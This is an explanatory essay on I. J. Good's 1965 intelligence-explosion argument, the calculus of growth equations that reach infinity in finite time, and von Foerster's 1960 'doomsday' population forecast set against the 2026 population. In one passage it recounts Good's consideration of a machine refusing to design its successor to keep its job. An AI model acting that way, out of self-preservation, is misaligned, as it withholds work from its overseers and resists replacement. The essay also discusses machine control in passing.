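# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the growth equation that reaches infinity in finite time

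## Constant and rising growth rates

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, with each round of improvement making the next larger or quicker. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, in a few sentences and without an equation. Other writers have since supplied equations. In some of them, the variable for machine ability exceeds every finite number before a particular date, while in others that look almost the same, it grows forever but stays finite on every date. The outcome can depend on a single exponent, as two equations from introductory calculus show.

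Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, but people who talk about AI use the word differently. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). By December he was saying that humanity stood "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). Altman meant a turning point in history, which Sanders notes has no agreed measurable threshold or set date. The two remarks would contradict each other if they referred to a date on a curve.

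The phrase "technological singularity" has long been used loosely. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change, the arrival of superintelligence and a horizon past which nobody can predict. Only one of the nine, which he labelled "infinite progress", has a quantity going to infinity in finite time, and he remarked that few people, if any, think it plausible. He also complained that critics assume every forecast of a technological singularity contains a mathematical one, and so dismiss the forecast as unphysical. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, keeps to the mathematical sense, in which the level in the model grows past every finite value before a fixed date. This finite-time singularity is a property of an equation, which a real process may or may not follow.

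### Level, rate of change and growth rate

Anything that grows, such as a town's population, a savings balance or some measure of what an AI system can do, has a level, I, which is its size at a given moment. Its rate of change, dI/dt, is how much the level rises per unit of time, roughly a small change in I divided by the short time it took. The growth rate is the rate of change divided by the level. A town of 1,000 that gains 100 people a year and a city of a million that gains 100,000 have very different rates of change, but both have a growth rate of 10% a year. The doubling time is how long the level takes to double.

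A differential equation relates a quantity's rate of change to its level. Wong (2019) stresses in *First Order ODEs*, a set of lecture notes from Duke University, that the unknown is a whole curve. Solving the equation means finding a curve I(t) whose slope satisfies it at every moment. Usually many curves do, and the starting level, I₀, determines which one applies.

### A constant growth rate

Suppose the growth rate is a constant, k. The rate of change is then k times the level:

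dI/dt = kI

To solve this, divide both sides by I, which leaves (1/I) dI/dt = k. The left side is the rate of change of ln I, the natural logarithm of the level. (A 1% rise in I adds about 0.01 to ln I whatever the size of I, so the logarithm tracks percentage growth.) The logarithm therefore climbs in a straight line:

ln I = ln I₀ + kt

Undoing the logarithm gives the level itself, with e standing for the number 2.718...:

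I = I₀e^(kt)

This is exponential growth. The level doubles when e^(kt) equals 2, which happens after a time of ln 2/k, or about 0.693/k. This doubling time does not depend on the level, so growing from one million to two million takes exactly as long as growing from 1 to 2.

For example, suppose I₀ is 1 and the growth rate is 10% a year. The level then doubles every 6.9 years. After ten years it is 2.72, slightly more than the 2.59 that a savings account would reach with 10% interest added once a year, because the equation adds growth continuously. The level takes 69 years to reach 1,000 and another 69 to reach a million. Each further factor of a thousand takes another 69 years, so the level remains finite at every finite time. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, gives this equation as Malthus's model of population and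 notes that its solution has no singularity at any finite time.

### A growth rate proportional to the level

Now let the growth rate rise in step with the level, so that it equals kI instead of k. A system twice as large then has twice the growth rate, and since the growth rate applies to twice as much, its rate of change is four times as great:

dI/dt = kI × I = kI^2

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/I, which shrinks towards zero as I grows. When I rises by a small amount, 1/I falls by that amount divided by I^2. (Going from 10 to 10.1, for instance, lowers 1/I from 0.1 to about 0.099, a drop of roughly 0.1/100.) So the rate of change of 1/I is −(1/I^2) dI/dt. Put kI^2 in place of dI/dt, and the squares cancel:

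rate of change of 1/I = −k

The reciprocal of the level thus falls at a constant speed, in a straight line that starts at 1/I₀:

1/I = 1/I₀ − kt

A straight line that slopes downward must hit zero, and when 1/I reaches zero, I is infinite. Turning the formula upside down gives the level and the date:

I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t), with t* = 1/(kI₀)

The curve is a hyperbola, so this is called hyperbolic growth. Yakovenko recommends plotting the reciprocal, 1/I, against time because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line, which is also why the reciprocal helps in the derivation. Extending the line to the time axis gives t*.

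In the formula for t*, kI₀ is the initial growth rate, so the time to reach infinity is one divided by that rate. This is ten years if growth starts at 10% a year and fifty years if it starts at 2%. With k held fixed, a higher starting level shortens the time. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech state that the curve can reach infinity within any period, however short, if the starting level is high enough.

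In the earlier example, the level starts at 1 and the initial growth rate is 10% a year, so k is 0.1 in both equations.

| Year | Level, constant growth rate | Level, growth rate proportional to level | Growth rate in the hyperbolic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% a year |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 20% |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 | 40% |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 | 80% |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 | 10,000% |
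| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

After a year the two curves agree to two decimal places. Someone with slightly noisy data from that first year could not tell them apart, although one reaches infinity nine years later and the other never does. Wong points out that these two equations also look similar, and that the point at which the second solution diverges does not appear in the equation, so one has to solve it to find that point.

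Each time the level doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes 5 years, the next 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... is 10, because each doubling takes exactly half of the time that is left. The level therefore doubles infinitely many times in 10 years, and so reaches infinity at year 10.

Nearly all the growth therefore comes at the very end. The level doubles only once in the first five years. After nine years, with nine tenths of the time gone, it is still only 10. It passes 1,000 less than four days before t* and a million about five minutes before.

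The equation cannot describe anything after t*. *Blow-up* (2026), a set of NYU course notes, gives an example that starts from 1/3 with k equal to 1. Its solution is 1/(3 − t), which reaches infinity at time 3. At time 4 the formula gives −1, which cannot be right, because the level starts above zero and the equation makes it rise at every moment. The formula's values after the singularity therefore do not solve the problem. The notes add that a physical quantity cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate at some time before t*.

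Ord takes the same view of the AI models and is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. Modellers usually claim that the curve fits for part of the way up. That can still be a strong claim, because the last stretch before t* covers so many doublings that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may fit over an enormous range of levels. But t* is almost certainly wrong as a forecast of infinity. It is safer to read it as the latest time by which something missing from the equation must have taken over.

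A missing term can also matter at the beginning. One exercise in the NYU notes subtracts a loss proportional to x, giving dx/dt = x^2 − x. If x starts above 1, the squared term is larger than the loss and x still reaches infinity in finite time. If x starts between 0 and 1, the loss is larger and x shrinks towards zero. The equation is the same in both cases, so the presence of a squared term does not guarantee a singularity.

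### Other exponents

The constant growth rate and the proportional one are two members of a larger family:

dI/dt = kI^p

The power p, called the returns exponent, measures how strongly the level I affects its own rate of change. Doubling I multiplies that rate of change by 2^p. Ord writes the exponent as r and Sandberg as φ. Dividing both sides of the equation by I gives the growth rate, kI^(p−1). The behaviour of each equation in the family depends on whether its growth rate falls, stays constant or rises as I increases.

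If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as the level rises. At p = 0 the rate of change is constant, so the level rises in a straight line. At p = 1/2 the level grows as the square of time, and for negative p it grows more slowly than a straight line. At p = 0.999 it eventually grows like the thousandth power of time, but an exponential still overtakes it. For every p below 1, the level eventually passes any given value but is finite at every point in time.

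At p = 1 the growth rate is constant and the growth exponential. Above 1 the growth rate rises with the level, and the earlier derivation works again with one change. Follow 1/I^(p−1) instead of 1/I. By the same rule of calculus its rate of change is −(p − 1)I^(−p) dI/dt, and once kI^p replaces dI/dt, the powers of I cancel and leave −(p − 1)k. So this quantity, too, falls in a straight line. It starts at 1/I₀^(p−1) and loses (p − 1)k per unit of time, which brings it to zero at

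t* = 1/((p − 1)kI₀^(p−1))

The factor kI₀^(p−1) is just the growth rate at the start. Call it g₀, and the formula becomes

t* = 1/((p − 1)g₀)

with the level along the way given by

I = I₀/(1 − t/t*)^(1/(p−1))

When p = 2, the curve is the hyperbola from before. For other values of p above 1, it is not exactly a hyperbola, but writers still call the growth hyperbolic. The date at which the level reaches infinity depends on the initial growth rate and on how far p exceeds 1. The next table applies the formulas to the same example, in which the level starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

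| Returns exponent p | Level at year 10 | Year in which the level reaches 1,000 | Year in which it reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9,990 | never |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 612 | never |
| 1 | 2.72 | 69 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 2 | infinite | 9.99 | 10 |

Lowering p from 2 to 1.1 moves the singularity from year 10 to year 100, and lowering it again to 1.01 would move it to year 1,000, but this does not remove it. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached the same result in a different way in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, started x at 1 and obtained x = (n/(n − t))^n, which goes to infinity at t = n. His n = 10 corresponds to p = 1.1. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity moves later without limit. It disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1, where the formula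 becomes e^t.

For a long time the curve with p = 1.1 is hard to distinguish from an exponential. Its first doubling takes 6.7 years, against 6.9 for the exponential, and each later doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a fixed percentage, they add up to a finite total, 100 years. The curve with p = 1.01 is even closer to an exponential. It reaches 1,000 in year 67, against year 69 for the exponential, more than nine centuries before the singularity. Knowing only that p is above 1 is therefore little help in predicting the next few decades. The size of (p − 1)g₀ matters more. A process with p = 1.1 that began at 100% a year would reach infinity in ten years, as would one with p = 2 that began at 10%.

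The formula for the level also shows how p affects the concentration of growth near the end. Each time the remaining time shrinks to a tenth, the level rises by a fixed factor, which is 10 when p is 2 and larger when p is closer to 1. For example, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve of this family to estimates of the world's economic output since 10,000 BCE and extended it to its singularity in 2047. On the extended curve, output is $500 trillion in 2037, ten years before the end, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. Output therefore grows about sixtyfold in nine years and again in the next eleven months, which corresponds to p of roughly 1.56. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, and he calls it a paradox that a curve that fits the past so well projects an impossible future.

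Within the family, growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1, with slower growth below that value and a singularity above it. Economists call this a knife edge, and it can seem odd for p to have exactly that value. Sandberg describes an argument from growth economics that p must be 1 when the level stands for knowledge. If p is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date in the future. If p is below 1, running the equation backwards brings knowledge to zero at a finite date in the past. Exponential growth avoids both results.

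Sandberg replies that a highly simplified model need not hold for all time. A model with a singularity may describe the present and near future well and then stop applying. This seems right, but it also limits what someone who believes p is above 1 can conclude. If the equation has to hold only for a while, the impossibility of infinite knowledge doesn't count against it, but a good fit today gives no evidence about the level close to t*. The sharp division at p = 1 depends on the assumption that the rate of change is a power of the level. Ord points out that other equations have solutions that outgrow every exponential but stay finite on every date.

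## Good's argument, 1951 to 1965

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who worked mainly in statistics. During the Second World War he helped break German ciphers at Bletchley Park, for a time on Alan Turing's team, and the two talked there about machine intelligence and automatic chess. Good later worked for the British government and, from 1967, at Virginia Polytechnic Institute. He told Banks in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996) that two things provoked his best-known article on AI. One was the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The other was a 1949 book by Donald Hebb, who theorized that groups of neurons firing together embody thoughts.

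Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* contains the phrase "intelligence explosion". He finished a draft in April 1963, amended it in May 1964, and published the article in 1965 in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. When he introduces the explosion, he cites three of his earlier texts, from 1951, 1959 and 1962.

### The idea before 1965

The earliest text is Good (1951), a review in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* of a volume on computers by the physicist D. R. Hartree. Hartree had an open mind about whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good replied that if future machines could do so, then machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently, since the problem was to find a suitable program. He thought a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could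 do its own programming", and that it might then become "a modern oracle". He ended the review there, without noting that such a machine might write a better version of itself, which might write a better one still.

Good made the argument in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, and nearly all of the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is about neurons and learning. On the last page, he supposed that once people had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race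 would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

On the same page, Good gives a second argument for sudden change, which does not depend on machines designing machines. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a "critical size". If so, there would be only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. People could produce this jump by steadily building larger machines, because the machines' usefulness would rise abruptly near the critical size. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

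Physicists use "critical size" for the smallest lump of uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Good did not say whether he had this meaning in mind. If he did, the comparison does not suggest a singularity, because the number of neutrons in a nuclear explosion grows exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor in each generation until the bomb blows itself apart.

In 1962 Good edited an anthology of what he called partly-baked ideas and contributed one on AI, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which ordered the steps toward an intelligence explosion by cost. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times more than that,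 but "a further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the baby Newton and beyond. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

At this stage, he wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". Medicine and other pressing fields would make "giant strides every month". A note explains that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition compares one speed with earlier speeds, so science would meet it by jumping to a hundred times its old pace and staying there permanently. The definition also applies to science, whereas the 1965 article describes an explosion of intelligence and does not define the word again.

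The one growth curve mentioned in the 1962 essay describes the work of people. Programmers could by then change a program in minutes instead of weeks, so Good expected work on AI to "expand exponentially during say the next eight years". He also expected the variety of applications to increase rapidly, and found it hard to see where they would reach saturation.

Good seriously considered that machines might never become very intelligent. People might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" at retrieving information, translating and writing music and poetry at great speed, mostly in a way that gifted people would find uninspired. If machine intelligence had such a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist, but he gave no argument for these odds. The ceiling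 he had in mind was also below the level of the most gifted people. He came closest to considering a ceiling far above them in another note, which suggested that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as businesses and countries do when they grow too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, though he preferred other explanations, such as the size of head that a human body can carry.

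In a bracketed comment at the end of the essay, signed "A. Ed.", the editor raised a different doubt. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. His example was psychical research, where he thought people might have an advantage because they could draw on experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The point does not depend on that example. Intelligence can rise quickly while the results people want from it arrive slowly. If designing better machines is itself one of the intractable problems, or becomes one after the easy improvements, the growth of intelligence slows down too.

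### The argument of 1965

Most of the 1965 article is about how the brain might store meanings and recall them. The argument for an explosion takes up one paragraph, and its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
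4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

For the first machine, the third step follows from the definition if one reads it generously. People designed this machine, so it is presumably about the best that people can design. If it surpasses them at design, in the sense that its designs are better and not just quicker or cheaper to produce, then it can design something better than itself. To repeat the step, the second machine has to be better than the first at design in particular, and there has to be something better still to design. Grant both of these every time, and the result is an endless sequence of machines in which each can design a better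 one. (The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more formal reconstruction in 2010.)

Good then supports the explosion only with the word "unquestionably". He had used the same word at this point in the argument in 1962, and "clearly" in 1959, also without giving a further reason. An account in Gizmodo calls the paragraph "a simple and elegant proof". The paragraph is close to a proof that the sequence exists, but it doesn't cover how large the improvements are or how long they take.

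The proviso about control applies only to the claim about the last invention. If the machine is not docile, the explosion still happens, and people still need to invent a way to control it. Good was unsure whether the machine would do more good than harm. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but remarked that "the sign is uncertain". He nevertheless opens the article by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. When he restates the argument in his conclusions, he omits the proviso.

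Good also considered a machine that refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, a plot he had found in a science fiction story. He answered that the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The sequence of designers can thus be a single machine at successive stages. The word "gradually" fits oddly with "explosion", which suggests that he was not picturing a particular growth curve.

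### Costs and forecasts

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

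Good did not explain the factor of two. It fits his 1962 picture, in which an ordinary baby and the baby Newton cost nearly the same. That picture is somewhat persuasive for brains, since Newton's was presumably not many times larger than anyone else's. But the factor of two gives little support for an explosion, because people would get an ultraintelligent machine by paying twice as much, without any machine having improved another. The claim makes the first such machine seem closer but leaves open what a further doubling of the cost would buy.

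Elsewhere in the article, Good supposed that builders could trade "money and complication" for ingenuity, so that a well-designed machine with 10^9 components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with 10^13. Careful design would then reduce the number of components needed by a factor of 10,000, a large gain for an ultraintelligent designer. But a designer can remove carelessness only once, and Good gave no reason to expect a second gain of that size from another source.

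In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if people managed to build one within the next century at all, would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. In 1962 his guess for "when all this will come to pass" was 1978. In the 1965 article he wrote only that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Both 1978 and the end of the century passed without such a machine. Good admitted to Banks that at Manchester, just after the war, he had thought one computer would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles.

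None of these dates marks a point at which intelligence becomes infinite. In the four texts, Good did not state a growth rate for intelligence or say whether the rate would rise, stay constant or fall. The 1965 article has equations for probability, information retrieval and the connections between neurons, and it gives a price of ten dollars for each artificial neuron, but Good did not apply any of this to the growth of intelligence.

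### Four sequences of better machines

Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and takes a year to design and build its successor, which scores 110. Good's premise implies that the successor can design a machine that scores above 110, but many different sequences of scores satisfy this.

If the gains halve each time, the levels are 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on. They approach 120 but never reach it, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... adds up to 20. This sequence meets the premise, since every machine can design a better one without end. But the tenth round adds only 0.02, so the growth is not an explosion in the usual sense.

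With equal gains of 10, the level rises to 110, 120, 130 and so on, and growth is linear. The level has no limit, but it takes 90 years to reach 1,000, by which time the growth rate has fallen from 10% a year to about 1%.

If each machine is instead 10% better than the one before, the level grows exponentially, to 110, 121, 133.1 and so on. It passes 1,000 in the 25th year and a million in the 97th, but it is finite on every date.

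For a singularity, the rounds must get shorter. Suppose the gains stay at 10%, but a better designer works faster, so that the time for each round is inversely proportional to the designer's level. The first round takes a year, the second 100/110 of a year, or about 0.91, and the third about 0.83. Each round takes 10/11 as long as the one before, so all of them together take 11 years. The machines are the same as in the exponential case, but infinitely many are now built within 11 years. At the end of each round the level is exactly 100/(1 − t/11), where t is the time in years. This is the hyperbola that solves dI/dt = kI^2, with its singularity at year 11.

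| Rounds completed (one year each, except in the last column) | Level, gains halve | Level, equal gains | Level, 10% gains | Year in which the 10% gains reach this level if rounds shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 1 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 121 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 161 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 259 | 6.76 |
| 25 | just under 120 | 350 | 1,083 | 9.98 |
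| 100 | just under 120 | 1,100 | 1.38 million | seven hours before year 11 |

The first round is identical in all four cases, so even exact measurements of it could not show which case applies.

Shorter rounds are not enough by themselves, because a singularity requires the times to add up to a finite total while the total gain grows without limit. If the gains halve each round, the shorter rounds produce infinitely many machines before year 11, but none reaches 120. If the gains instead stay at 10 points and the time for a round is again inversely proportional to the designer's level, the rounds take 1, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.77 years and keep shrinking towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The level takes 23.5 years to reach 1,000 and another 23.1 to reach 10,000, which is very nearly exponential growth.

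Good's definition of "explosive" could fit more than one of the four sequences. If each round took a day instead of a year, the sequence with equal gains would add 3,650 points in a year. That growth might well be faster than anything in the history of science, but it would still be linear. Even the sequence with halving gains could qualify for a while if its first gain were 10,000 points instead of 10.

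Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. He presented this as a consequence of the intelligence explosion, but it follows from his definition of the machine. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at inventing. If people can control it, they no longer need to invent anything, even if it never builds a successor.

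### What the hyperbolic equation adds

Some later writers still see a singularity in the passage. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, acknowledges that Good did not explicitly develop such a model, but reads his words as anticipating a "strong" singularity, meaning one reached in finite time. This seems to read too much into a paragraph that mentions neither a rate nor a time. Kendiukhov's own model is more useful here because it shows how much one must add to Good's argument to get a finite-time singularity.

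In that model, A is the level of AI and I is the fixed intelligence of the human engineers who improve it. While people do the engineering, A grows at the rate kIA, which is exponential because k and I are constants. When A reaches I, AI takes over the engineering, so A replaces I and the rate becomes kA^2. To illustrate, Kendiukhov lets A start at a hundredth of the human level and double every 18 months, as processor performance had done. Exponential growth then lasts ten years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later.

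Good's argument provides the change of engineers, but not the exponential growth beforehand or the assumption that an engineer twice as intelligent doubles the growth rate. Kendiukhov shows that if the growth rate instead depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, the same change of engineers leads to no singularity.

Deriving an equation of the form dI/dt = kI^p, with p above 1, from Good's premises requires at least six additional assumptions. The last three overlap with the third, because a shortage of some input, a minimum time per round or a ceiling would each reduce the returns at some level. But these limits have different causes, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

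1. Intelligence has a numerical scale. "Better" puts machines in order without saying how far apart they are. If only the order counts, the levels 110, 115, 117.5 and the levels 110, 121, 133.1 are the same sequence. The returns exponent has no meaning until someone has chosen a unit. Good counted neurons, components and dollars, but he did not offer any of them as a measure of intelligence.

2. Design skill tracks that scale. The first machine designs well because, by definition, it does everything well. Its successors might be better at medicine or chess and no better at designing machines. In the equation, a single number stands both for what the designers improve and for how good they are at improving it.

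3. Returns are more than proportional at every level. Doubling the level must more than double its rate of change, and this must continue however high the level goes. Suppose that in the hyperbolic example the growth rate rises with the level until the level is 10,000, shortly before year 11, and then stays constant. It is by then about 909% a year, so the level doubles every 28 days from that point on. This would fit Good's "giant strides every month", and the level would never become infinite.

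4. No other input is scarce. Good's machine improves itself by acquiring equipment, which someone has to make and pay for. If twice the level needs twice the equipment, and factories can expand the supply by only 5% a year, then the level cannot grow faster than 5% a year in the long run, however clever the designer. Good's trade between ingenuity and components would loosen this limit. For a singularity, ingenuity would have to go on replacing components indefinitely.

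5. A round has no minimum time. In the example with shortening rounds, the hundredth round takes 42 minutes and the two-hundredth less than a fifth of a second. In that time a machine has to design its successor, build it and, if it resembles the machines that Good expected, educate it as well. If no round can take less than a day, growth becomes exponential from the 63rd round on, at 10% a day.

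6. Machine intelligence has no ceiling. Good's "odds on" referred to a ceiling below the most gifted people, and the equation needs there to be none at any height. Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits exist but considers them so high that a model can ignore them. For Good's purposes that may be right. A ceiling at a million times the human level would still leave people far behind, but it would rule out a singularity.

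## The 1960 population equation and its forecast for 2026

When Good published his article in 1965, an equation for world population that reaches infinity at a finite date had already made headlines. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They fitted a hyperbola to population estimates spanning two thousand years, and the title gives the date when their curve reaches infinity. That date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

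### Why a larger population might grow faster

The three authors started from the exponential equation dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year. They called a, the population's growth rate, the "productivity" of the individual.

Biologists usually assume that the growth rate a falls as the population N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. In the simplest version, a falls linearly with N and the population levels off. The resulting logistic curve fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

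Von Foerster and his colleagues doubted that it fits people. They borrowed an idea from game theory. Animals that communicate poorly play something close to a zero-sum game against one another, in which one animal's gain is another's loss. People can talk, so they can form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player whose opponent is nature. A larger coalition may be better at overcoming hazards and may even improve living conditions. As evidence the authors mentioned the growth of cities and of mass communication. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

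a = a0N^(1/k)

Here a0 and k are constants that the authors estimated from data. (Their k is an exponent and has nothing to do with the k in dI/dt = kI^p.) Putting this growth rate into dN/dt = aN gives

dN/dt = a0N^(1 + 1/k)

The returns exponent p is therefore 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for every positive k. Choosing this form guaranteed a singularity, so the data could determine only its date and the shape of the curve. The argument about coalitions makes it plausible that the growth rate rises with population over some range, but it gives no reason why the rise should follow a power law or continue at every size.

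### The fit and the date

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding some that seemed to copy one another. The solution of their equation is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left until the singularity and K is a constant. A least-squares fit gave these values:

- k = 0.990 ± 0.009
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- date of the singularity = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years

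The estimates had a root-mean-square deviation of about 7% from the curve. The authors had introduced a as a "weak function" of N, but a k of 0.990 makes p about 2.01, so the relative growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. The formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and the population doubles in half the remaining time.

The authors calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. They ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but puts a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They conceded that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far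 back.

The choice of day was a joke. Von Foerster was born on 13 November, as the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The figure 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, which is consistent with his birthday, but an error of five and a half years either way is too large to single out Friday 13 November. That error includes only how far scatter in the data could move the date if the equation is right, not the possibility that the population stops following the equation.

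Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite, and Time magazine reported this in 1960. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, describes its purpose as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Von Foerster and his coauthors used the date to argue for population control. They wrote that technology had always kept people fed and would do so for at least three more generations, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

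They were vague about how to do it. They listed others' proposals, including legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether they had birth control or coercion in mind. He found a letter in von Foerster's papers from a woman in Nova Scotia, who wrote that the problem would soon disappear if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. This suggests he favoured choice, though a private reply to a moving letter is limited evidence of what all three authors meant.

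### Forecast and outcome

The table compares the formula with the actual population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 | 23% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 268% |

At the start of 2026 the formula gives about 205 billion people, and by July it gives more than twice as many. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for 1 July 2026 as 8.301 billion, from the 2024 revision of its World Population Prospects. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. Even if the singularity is at the late end of the error range, in 2032, and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives 31 billion for July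 2026, still far above both figures.

For about three decades, however, the population was ahead of the formula. Mathematicians and demographers had called the work "ridiculous" in letters to Science, but the formula beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to bdnews24.com (2026), in *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026*. A list by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, includes his 1987 contribution to Science, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993, but Willms, in the 2010 talk *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, says the population was still ahead in 1994. The difference is unimportant because the two curves were crossing at about that time.

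The formula's good fit over three decades is weaker evidence for hyperbolic growth than it appears. The population it predicts doubles between 1960 and 1993, and exponential growth at a steady 2.1% a year would have produced the same doubling.

The growth rate departed from the formula long before 1993. It peaked at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2025), when the formula gave only 1.6%. In a hyperbola, the rate keeps rising with the population, so the formula's rate passed the falling actual rate in the 1970s. The actual population was still ahead of the formula's, and it took roughly another twenty years of slower growth to erase that lead. Someone who watched only the population would therefore have noticed the change about thirty years after it began.

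The doubling times show the same break. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, dates the first billion to 1805, the second to 1926, the fourth to 1974 and the eighth to 2022, so the doublings took 121, 48 and 48 years. On a hyperbola with p close to 2, each doubling should take about half as long as the one before, so the last should have taken about 24 years. The two equal doubling times are partly a coincidence, though Hart calls the recent growth "merely exponential". The growth rate was rising for much of 1926–1974 and falling for most of 1974–2022, and by 2026 it was 0.83% a year.

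A later singularity does not fix the problem either. An online demonstration, *End of the world in 2026?*, offers a fit with k = 1.17 and a singularity around 2100. The curve implies a growth rate of about 1.6% in 2026, nearly twice the actual rate, although it looks reasonable on a graph of the population. Willms added data from 1960 to 2010, concluded that the data no longer supported the model, and proposed equations in which the population levels off.

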